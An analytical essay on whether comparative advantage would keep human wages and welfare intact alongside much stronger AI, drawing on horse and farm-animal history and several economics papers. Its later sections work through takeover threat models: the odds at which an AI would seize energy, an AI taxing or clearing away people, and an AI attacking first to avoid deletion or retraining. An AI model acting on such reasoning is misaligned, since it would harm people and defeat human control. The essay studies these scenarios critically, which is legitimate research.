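Suppose an AI can turn one unit of energy into either 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B. A person can make one unit of either in a day. The AI gives up two units of A for each unit of B it makes, but the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in B.

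The AI can make a B itself for 0.02 units of energy, so it will never pay more than that for one, however well the person bargains. If a day's upkeep costs the person 0.1 units, the highest possible wage covers a fifth of it.

Trade still doubles the person's income, from a tenth of what they need to a fifth. The 0.02 units would buy two As, and without trading the person could have made only one A in a day.

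Before the AI came along, this person presumably had a field that supplied the 0.1 units. If they keep the field, they can live as before, and whatever they earn from the AI is a bonus. Ricardo's countries are in this position, since they can always go back to feeding themselves. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that his model also requires the trading partners to own themselves.

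A tenant is in more trouble. After eating what the field produces, the tenant can offer the landlord at most one B a day in rent. An AI could use the same energy to make five Bs, so it could easily outbid the tenant.

Comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. Around a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although they all have a comparative advantage in something. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that with AI, people could similarly keep their comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while wages collapsed and most of the gains went to the owners of capital.

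### Four conditions for hiring an ant

One critic of Grace's argument thinks trade with ant colonies would work only under four conditions:

1. People could communicate with the colonies cheaply.
2. The colonies kept their bargains.
3. People could find useful tasks that the colonies would do reliably.
4. People couldn't make a technology that did the same work with fewer resources.

The fourth condition also covers redesigning the worker, for example by engineering ants that ate less and demanded a smaller share of the gains.

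On this view, human workers could meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth, because some technology could do anything a person does with fewer resources. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use people as a source of power. They could have paid people to pedal generators instead, and some would have done it reliably, but pedalling is a very inefficient way to make electricity. Someone who produces 100 watts for eight hours generates 0.8 kilowatt-hours, worth less than 15 cents, and eats food containing about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of energy that day.

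The fourth condition is stricter than trade requires. The AI in the energy example would still gain by paying 0.01 units for a B if it could find someone whose living costs were already covered, perhaps by a pension. The condition does rule out an AI that supports people because of the work they do.

Even the deal with the pensioner only works if it takes almost no effort to arrange. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to economists who make the comparative advantage argument, notes that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. Managing the cafeteria ants raised the same problem. People may also waste whatever the employer gives them to work with. If AI drivers crash less often, having a human drive an expensive van could lose money even if the human works for free.

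The claim that people fail the fourth condition is a prediction about technology, and economics can't settle it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, which is little power for the range of physical and mental work it can do. But Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that people didn't evolve to do modern jobs. They get tired, lose concentration and forget things. An AI without these faults could produce more per unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

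Redesigning an AI worker is also much easier than breeding a gentler bee. Raising a human worker takes about 20 years and perhaps $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes minutes. That difference matters less for today's adults, whose employers would only have to cover their upkeep, than for whether anyone would pay to raise the next generation.

People could also try redesigning themselves, by making their bodies smaller or even running their minds as software. In the energy example, they would have to cut their upkeep by 80% just to break even. If the AI then improved, they would have to cut it again.

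### What happened to the horses

For a long time, new technology made horses more useful. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as it could in a cart, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. Railways destroyed competing coach services, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

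The historian Matthew Lowenstein says that some people expected canals, railways or even bicycles to replace the horse. They were right that technology would eventually replace it but underestimated how hard that would be.

The United States had 21.2 million horses in 1900, about 2.9 million of them off farms, according to census figures reprinted in Roberts's *The Horse*. The later figures below include mules, and those from 1945 onwards come from USDA and count only animals on farms.

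| Year | US horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1940 | about 14.5 million |
| 1945 | 11.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1954 | 4.1 million |
| 1959 | 3.0 million |

Over the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, as Southeast AgNet (2026) reports.

Horses kept their comparative advantage even as their employment fell. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means 5 fewer ton-miles of hauling for the horse and 10 fewer for the tractor, so the horse should plough. Every acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer.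 If it costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer loses money by keeping it.

Optimists about AI expect it to make food and other necessities much cheaper, so that people could live on lower wages. Whether they could would depend on whether wages or living costs fell faster. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses still cost more to keep than their work was worth, possibly because stables, vets and the farmer's own time didn't get cheaper too. This weakens the comparison with people somewhat, because AI might reduce the cost of nearly everything a person needs, whereas the tractor mostly reduced the cost of feed.

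Land was a large part of the horse's upkeep. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that feeding horses and mules took about 93 million acres of American cropland at the peak in 1915, or more than three acres per animal. A farmer who bought a tractor could use that land to grow crops for sale, much as the landlord in the energy example could find a better tenant.

Lowenstein says that people like horses, but not enough to keep so much land set aside for them forever. Affection did save some horses. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* gives an estimate of 9.2 million American horses in 2003, including those not on farms. That is about a third of the 1920 number, although the counts aren't strictly comparable. Most of the jobs that remain, such as racing and giving pony rides, require an actual horse.

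Most unemployed horses didn't go to the glue factory, at least at first, though people often say they did. *Learning more from horse employment history* cites Olmstead and Rhode's figures for 1940, when 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms and only 19,000 of them went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The share rose later but stayed below half. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor and presumably didn't replace them when they died. If an AI treated people this way, there would eventually be very few people, without anyone having to be killed.

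### Pigeons, canaries and rats

Messenger pigeons remained useful for a while where the technology replacing them had gaps. In 1850, Paul Reuter, who later founded the news agency, used pigeons to carry news between Aachen and Brussels because the telegraph lines didn't yet meet. Once the lines were joined, he no longer needed them. Armies kept pigeons for another century because radios could fail, but the US Army gave up its birds in the 1950s and the Swiss army did the same in the 1990s.

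British coal miners used canaries to detect carbon monoxide because the birds collapse from it before people do. Electronic detectors began replacing the last of them in 1986. The canaries were useful to the mines only because they were so sensitive to the gas, which left little other work for them once detectors took over.

Some animals have kept their jobs. Airports still use sniffer dogs, and APOPO's rats still look for landmines. The US Navy said in 2012 that underwater robots would take over some of the work of its mine-hunting dolphins, but it was still training dolphins a decade later.

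Dogs and rats still have work because they are better or cheaper than the available machines at part of the job. They could lose that work once somebody builds a cheap portable sensor that detects scents as well as a dog, just as canaries were replaced by gas detectors. So none of these animals is evidence that comparative advantage can protect a worker who is worse at everything.

Oxen still plough small farms in countries such as Ethiopia, even though a tractor can do nearly everything an ox does, and faster. Tractors there are scarce and expensive, so it makes sense to use them where they are worth most and leave the other work to oxen. Some economists think people could keep their jobs for much the same reason.

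### Could scarce computing power protect wages?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reposts and clarifies an argument he first made in 2024. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but says it will always need computing power, which is limited, while people don't need any.

Suppose an AI could use the same computing power to give a medical appointment worth $1,000 or do engineering worth $2,000. Using it for the appointment gives up $1,000 of value. A human doctor whose appointment is worth $200 should see the patient instead, even though the AI is five times better at it. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues similarly that people are short of time and AI is short of computing power, and that this difference is enough to keep people employed.

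This is a good answer to anyone who thinks being worse than a machine means being unemployed. But how much the doctor can earn depends on how valuable the computing power remains. Smith says more AI will make society richer, which will raise demand for AI, so the value lost by diverting it from its best use will keep rising without limit.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a different result. He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with enough computing power. As computing power grows without limit, the value of one more unit eventually settles at a constant. A worker can't earn more than the value of the computing power that would replace them, for the same reason nobody in the energy example can earn more than 0.02 units. So the economy keeps growing, but wages level off, and workers' share of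 total income falls towards zero.

Whether AI and people would specialise, as Freedonia and Sylvania did, may depend on which of Restrepo's two types of work is involved. Growth requires ever more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and moving goods, but it can continue without more "supplementary" work, which might include hospitality and the arts. If bottleneck work were left to people, their fixed number would hold back growth, so AI would eventually do that work too. People might keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but only because they would do them too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

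By rough estimates, computing power is still scarce. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10<sup>22</sup>, equivalent to between 10,000 and a million brains, in a world with about 8 billion people. At the middle estimate, capacity would have to double about 16 times to match everybody's brains. This comparison is very crude, because an AI doesn't have to do a job the way a brain does. But if capacity doubled every year, the shortage that Smith relies on might last only a couple of decades.

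Restrepo also finds that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that this argument fails if the zone needs land or other resources that the AI economy would also use, although he expects AI to help expand their supply.

Barnett is more worried about those resources. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

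Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>, with a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, K is machines and buildings, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. Barnett counts AIs as workers, so AI increases L enormously.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI multiplies the number of workers by 1,000. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If people and AIs also build 1,000 times as many machines and buildings, wages still fall by half because the amount of land can't increase. Technology would then have to become twice as productive to restore them.

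Barnett thinks better technology may well keep wages up for many years. But it can't do so forever, because growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

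Smith agrees with more of this than his title suggests. He says comparative advantage protects people only if AI faces a limit that they don't. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. In his 2026 introduction, he says the real economic danger is that AI will take up too much energy and land, and he supports laws to stop data centres from doing so. He also thinks most governments would step in before people starved.

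*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this is now a political argument rather than an economic one, which seems right. A law that reserved farmland for food might work very well, but people would then be eating because of the law rather than because of comparative advantage.

### Are people harder to replace than horses?

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that models like Barnett's wrongly treat AI and people as perfect substitutes. Even people with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other. If AI and people were, an AI that could replace ten programmers could also replace exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. In reality, an AI might replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Engines, by contrast, were about equally superior to horses at everything, he says. *You are not a horse* also says that the pessimists'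 argument depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution.

The history of the tractor doesn't fit Tabarrok's account very well. Early tractors could plough, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops until the Farmall appeared in 1924. *Mechanization*, a USDA history, adds that they were too big for smaller farms. According to a 1915 sales booklet, farmers would always have to keep some horses for light jobs, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. So tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses for decades, and then engineers fixed most of the imperfections.

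Imperfect substitutes can also be too cheap for people to compete with. *What about the horses*, a response to Tabarrok, describes a hypothetical AI that runs on 10 watts and is twice as good as the best economists and 1,000 times as good as the best programmers. Five watts' worth of AI could then replace an economist, who needs 100 watts to stay alive. The economist would still do better to stay in economics than to retrain as a programmer, but would earn 95 watts less than they need to live.

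Tabarrok's second point, that people can use new technology while horses can't drive tractors, is stronger. Farmers still earn a living even though food has become far cheaper, because each of them now produces so much more. But this will continue only if a person with the latest tools is still worth hiring when an AI could use those tools alone. In a simple model discussed alongside *Learning more from horse employment history*, people stay employed if the technology that helps them improves fast enough compared with the technology that replaces them. In this model, if the helpful technology improves by 1 or 2% a year and the replacement technology by 10% or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

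People might keep physical work for longer. Some tasks that are easy for people, such as walking around a cluttered room, are very hard for computers, while some that are hard for people, such as mathematics, are relatively easy for computers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this difference to Restrepo's model of the economy and finds that if automating essential physical work took enough computing power, people could go on doing it for a long time and keep a share of the income. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people's advantage will narrow to physical work and work whose results are hard to measure, and that neither is likely to stay safe for long.

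Customers may also prefer a human. *What will remain for people to do* argues that people will still want some things made or done by other people, and will insist on human judgment in some moral decisions. Chess players still have jobs even though a phone can beat them. Pony rides sell for a similar reason, because customers want a pony. This kind of demand could support a lot of people if the customers were rich enough, but nobody knows how many.

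A collapse in wages doesn't look imminent even in fairly dramatic forecasts. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030. In that case, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than without AI, and wages in other jobs grow faster. But the scenarios stop in 2030, and Barnett's predictions are mostly about later years.

### Who owns the AI?

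In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also earn income from investments. They work for Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in people believing this. But their argument does work for people with enough investment income. If somebody in the energy example earns 0.02 units a day from work and 1 unit a day from shares in the AI, they have ten times what they need and can stop making Bs.

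People without shares would depend on those who had them, or on governments. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Smith worries that a few owners would become extremely rich while everyone else got a small pay rise. These problems are serious, but they are between people, who can vote, tax and strike.

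One of Smith's worries is that an AI might own itself. It would then keep the income from its work and decide how to spend it. Tabarrok's third reason for optimism is that people will own AI and spend much of the proceeds on things that other people make, but an AI with its own money might have no use for services such as haircuts or table service.

People could still own things that the AI needed. If it needed land for data centres, landowners could charge a high rent, and Restrepo points out that income from land could rise even if wages fell. Horses couldn't own land, so when the fields that grew their hay became more valuable for other crops, the farmers kept the extra income.

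## Would a much stronger AI trade with people or take from them?

Owning land that an AI needs can make people rich only if the AI pays for the land instead of taking it. This problem doesn't arise in Ricardo's model, because both countries can refuse to trade.

Suppose Freedonia had conquered Sylvania instead of trading buns for hotdogs with it. Freedonia would still want the Sylvanians to make hotdogs, because that takes the least work overall. But it could keep all the hotdogs and send no buns back. The Sylvanians could no longer choose to live on their own, and they would be worse off than if they did, even though comparative advantage would still determine who did which job.

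### One chance in fifty thousand

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* why a strong AI might prefer conquest. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 instead of 20.

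But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one. If the person makes 100 videos a day, the AI could make 50,000 with the same energy. Armstrong concludes that if the world lasted only that day, the AI would try to seize the energy even if it had only a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding.

This gets around Grace's point that nobody can steal a service before someone performs it, because the AI doesn't have to steal videos if it can take the energy used to make them.

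One in 50,000 is too low, though. Trade saves the AI 10 joules per video, or 1,000 joules a day, which is enough for 50 more videos. If a failed attempt ends the trade, the AI is risking 50 videos to get 50,000, so it needs at least a one in 1,000 chance of success. The break-even odds stay the same with a longer future, because the trade is then worth more too, although Armstrong says the AI would rebel at even worse odds.

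The odds change far more if the AI has property to lose. Suppose it owns as much energy as the person does, and people would confiscate all of it after a failed rebellion. It can make 50,000 videos a day in peace, so it should rebel only if it has a slightly better than even chance of winning. Armstrong's argument is therefore most worrying when an AI owns nothing, as is legally the case for AI systems today.

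Armstrong says that countries rarely have such a large advantage over each other, and that much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would struggle to take over. He also doubts that American leaders and voters would agree to invade Britain, even if it were in America's interest, but an AI wouldn't have to persuade voters.

### When would it hold back?

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, is a more optimistic attempt to work out what such an AI would do. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own. He uses these symbols for what the AI gets:

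| Symbol | What the AI gets |
|---|---|
| S | Taking everything at once |
| T | Taking a share and leaving the rest |
| s | Robbing people who have little to take |
| E | Paying for the zinc |
| I | Ignoring people and doing something else |

Thompson starts with an AI that people can still punish, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would rather steal than pay, but would rather pay than steal and be punished. People will punish it only if punishing it costs them less than the theft does. Suppose the AI wants zinc, and stealing it would cost people $100 million. If cutting off the AI's power would cost them $60 million, they would do it, so the AI pays for the zinc. If it would cost them $150 million because hospitals rely on the same AI, they wouldn't, so the AI steals.

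Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, so people can flee to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets S once, then only s in each later period because people have left. If it takes only a share, people stay and it gets T every period.

The choice depends on how patient the AI is. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ (delta), which is the value today of getting one unit in the next period. The two options are worth:

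Taking everything: S + δs/(1 − δ)

Skimming: T/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that skimming is at least as good if T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, skimming forever is worth at least as much as taking everything only when δ is at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3, both are worth 120, because taking everything yields 100 now plus 20 from the leftovers.

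Fleeing might be difficult because people can't move a zinc mine. Thompson assumes they can bring some of their capacity to produce zinc with them, which is true of their skills and some of their machines but not of the ore. Fleeing also helps only if the local AI's rivals would take less from them, and the rivals could agree not to.

Thompson also considers a single dominant AI that people can't escape. The same condition applies, but now s is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down to rule has reason to take less than one passing through.

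The AI never trades in either of these cases because Thompson assumes that paying for zinc is worth less to it than any kind of theft, including robbing people who have little left. In the example above, this means E must be below 10. But people who are paid might produce much more than people who are taxed. If paying brought the AI 45 per period after costs, it would gain more by trading than by taking 40. Thompson comes close to making this point when he says that the AI might limit its own powers, for instance by fixing its tax rate, so that people would produce more.

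Otherwise, the good outcome in these cases is that the AI takes as much as it can without ruining its supply. Thompson accepts that this could be slavery, with the AI as "a rational slave-owner". He argues the AI would still avoid pointless cruelty, and would feed, treat and educate people if that made them more productive. But slave owners used the whip because it got more work out of people, so self-interest would prevent only cruelty that didn't make people more productive.

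### Getting paid first

In Thompson's last case, the AI meets people only once and has no stake in what they produce afterward. It will take any large stock of zinc it finds. People know this, so they produce only enough to live on.

The AI can then rob them of the little they have, ignore them and get I by doing something else, or pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. Getting the zinc later is worth βE to the AI, where β (beta) is its discount factor over this shorter wait. It pays in advance if βE is at least I, which means β ≥ I/E. If E is 50 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.6.

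People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what they have. They don't have to trust the AI, since it has already paid. They don't need to organise a strike, because anyone who produces extra zinc before being paid loses it. Thompson borrows this arrangement from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, in which stronger traders paid in advance and producers with little worth stealing owed them the goods.

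This is a clever answer to why people would believe the AI, but Thompson has changed the order of the payoffs. Paying for zinc was the AI's worst option and is now its second best, after taking a large stock. If paying were still worth less than robbing poor people, the AI would never pay in advance.

An AI that could take all of people's zinc could presumably also force them to dig up more by hurting them, since it could easily see whether they were digging. Withholding work is a much stronger threat when the job needs care that nobody can check, like searching a minefield.

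### What if the AI wants the land more?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could encourage them to plunder, although some safety researchers hope it would make them less likely to seek power.

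But the AI has a reason to preserve people's output only if that output stays worth having. Thompson relies on comparative advantage for this, but a worker can have a comparative advantage and still produce less than their upkeep. Suppose there is a one in three chance each year that robots will make human miners' labor worthless. Taxes then lose a third of their expected value for each year the AI has to wait for them, so even a perfectly patient AI would be on the borderline between taxing people and taking everything now.

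Thompson also doesn't give the AI the option to clear people away and use their land and energy itself. Suppose clearing them costs 300 at the start, for weapons and robots, and then brings in 60 a year instead of the 40 from taxes. The table shows what each option is worth to the AI, with S, T and s as before.

| Discount factor (δ) | Take everything once | Tax people | Clear them away |
|---|---|---|---|
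| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −180 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 900 |

A moderately patient AI taxes people, but a very patient one (δ above about 0.93) gets rid of them because it has long enough to recover the cost. These numbers are invented, and if the land brought in less than 40 a year without people on it, the AI would never gain by removing them. But if the AI has a better use for the resources that keep people alive, its patience protects people much less than Thompson suggests.

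Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example with pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop. But an AI that needs nothing from people presumably doesn't need their money either, so it's hard to see what they could offer it, or what the ants in Hawking's valley could offer the engineer.

### Cows, hens and bees

Most farm animals are in the position people would be in under a single dominant AI. A dairy cow can't punish the farmer or move to a better farm. The farmer could sell the cow for beef today, but several years of milk are worth more, so the farmer feeds it and takes the milk.

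A farmer has less reason to keep a hen as its output falls. If a hen that used to bring in 40 now brings in only 20, keeping it makes sense only if the farmer's discount factor is at least 0.89, up from 0.67. Commercial farms usually kill laying hens at around two years old or younger, although a hen can live for several years more. The farmer can also replace an old hen with a young one, so even a farmer who cares a lot about future egg production may not keep a particular hen.

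Bees have slightly more power. They can sting, but a beekeeper has smoke and a veil. They can also fly away, which makes them the closest match to Thompson's people who flee to a rival. Beekeepers put out empty boxes to attract stray swarms. But a swarm can't find out how much honey the new owner will take, so beekeepers don't have to compete by taking less.

Animals rarely withhold work to get better terms. Some traditional breeds of cattle won't let down their milk unless their calf is nearby, which looks a bit like a strike. Farmers have got around this by showing the cow a calf's skin stuffed with straw.

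Talking would help animals most when payment comes in advance, because that requires a promise. A beekeeper who puts syrup in a hive can't get the bees to agree to anything in return. If a cow could talk, it could demand better hay before giving any more milk. But the farmer could respond by threatening to have it slaughtered, and Thompson's AI might respond to people's demands with a similar threat.

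### No theft and no trade

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider an economy in which nobody steals, and find that people and very powerful AIs might not trade with each other at all.

In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates. Everyone divides their spending in the same proportions each round, and a dollar spent with a particular seller always brings the same benefit. People and AIs can also spend money on making things for themselves, in which case they keep the money. They all try to get the most benefit in the long run.

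Suppose there is one person and one AI, and the AI spends all its money on what the person makes. The person ends up with all the money if they buy nothing from the AI, and half if they buy everything from it. Buying from the AI is therefore worthwhile only if its goods bring at least twice as much benefit per dollar as homemade ones. If homemade bread brings 10 units of benefit per dollar and the AI's bread brings 15, the person is better off with homemade, because half of 15 is only 7.5. If the AI's bread brings 25, buying it makes sense, because half of 25 is 12.5. Trade happens only if the AI also at least doubles its benefit per dollar by buying from the person.

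Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs never buy from people, because they always get more for their money from each other. Any money that people spent on the AIs would never come back, so in the long run people don't buy from them either. This is why the title calls superintelligence useless.

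People can't keep buying from AIs forever if none of the money returns to them. But this model assumes that an AI gets a fixed benefit from each dollar it spends on human work, so people can't attract its business by lowering their prices. If a human plumber charged less, the AI would get more plumbing for its dollar, and at some price it should hire the plumber. Comparative advantage depends on price changes like this, so the model rules it out.

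The doubling rule comes from another strange assumption, that the amount of bread someone gets by baking at home depends on how much money they have. In reality, it depends more on their time and flour. Many people buy bread that is only slightly better value than baking their own.

Even if the conclusion were right and people and the AI were useless to each other, that would be a fairly good outcome for people, who could go on trading among themselves as before. Cai and colleagues get this outcome by leaving out competition for land and the theft that Thompson worries about.

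### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making trade more attractive to AIs than taking by giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can.

They are mainly interested in AIs that are roughly as capable as people, so that neither side can be sure of winning a fight. At the moment, a company can delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. A capable AI with such goals would have a reason to attack before that happened, and people would have a reason to shut it down before it attacked. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs:

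| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets more by attacking, no matter what the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because whoever won a war would also control the courts that were supposed to enforce the treaty. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which people gave an AI some computing power in return for a new vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, and the two sides can keep making deals after that.

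This leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed. But with these payoffs, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. With a deal every day, the AI would have to value next year at least about 80% as much as this year, which seems reasonable. With one deal a year, it would have to be almost perfectly patient. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements and say their numbers are only illustrative, so the proposal could still work, but trade has to be frequent or very valuable.

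Each side also has to believe that the other won't attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to the AI. If it thinks there is more than a 9% chance that people will attack, it should attack too. If trade is worth 6,000, that threshold rises to 50%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights before they become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein think protections like those in animal cruelty laws would work less well than contracts. A right not to be deleted needlessly would burden people and benefit them little, so an AI would expect them to drop it once it became inconvenient. They use factory farming as an example of how rarely people grant burdensome rights out of kindness. Contracts are more credible because people also lose if they stop honouring them.

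Armstrong's example supports giving AIs property. The AI that owned nothing was willing to rebel with a one in 1,000 chance of success, while the AI that had as much energy as the person would rebel only if its chance was slightly better than even. People can also fine an AI that has money, though an AI that already expects people to delete it has little reason to fear a fine.

But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that property could also help an AI win a war, since one that would have lost might use its earnings to become strong enough to win. They suggest banning AIs from investing in weapons, or from improving themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people. People would then be in roughly the position of a macaque that has stolen a phone, because the phone matters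 much more to its owner than to the macaque.

None of this would restrain an AI that could win easily and had no use for people. "We are dead either way," they write. They also accept that trade would break down if the AI was short of energy, because it would want the energy people need to live. An AI that kept every contract could still legally buy up farmland until poor people couldn't afford food.

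*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a procedure for shutting down dangerous AIs would be at least as safe and practical if AIs had rights, in reply to critics who worry that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch. This is plausible because the law already lets people defend themselves against other people who have rights, but the procedure's speed matters a lot. A week-long court hearing could be too slow for an AI that can copy itself in minutes.

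*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligence would have rational reasons to stay loyal to this arrangement. But it also proposes making these rights inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. That would weaken the case for giving AIs property so that they have something to lose, because a court couldn't threaten to confiscate computing power that an AI had a permanent right to keep.

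Companies might also resist giving AIs rights. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, raises the question of whether they could profitably make AIs that had them. A company that spent billions training an AI might not want it to be free to accept a better offer elsewhere. To keep the AI, the company could design it not to want to leave, much as some beekeepers clip a queen's wings so that she can't fly off with a swarm.
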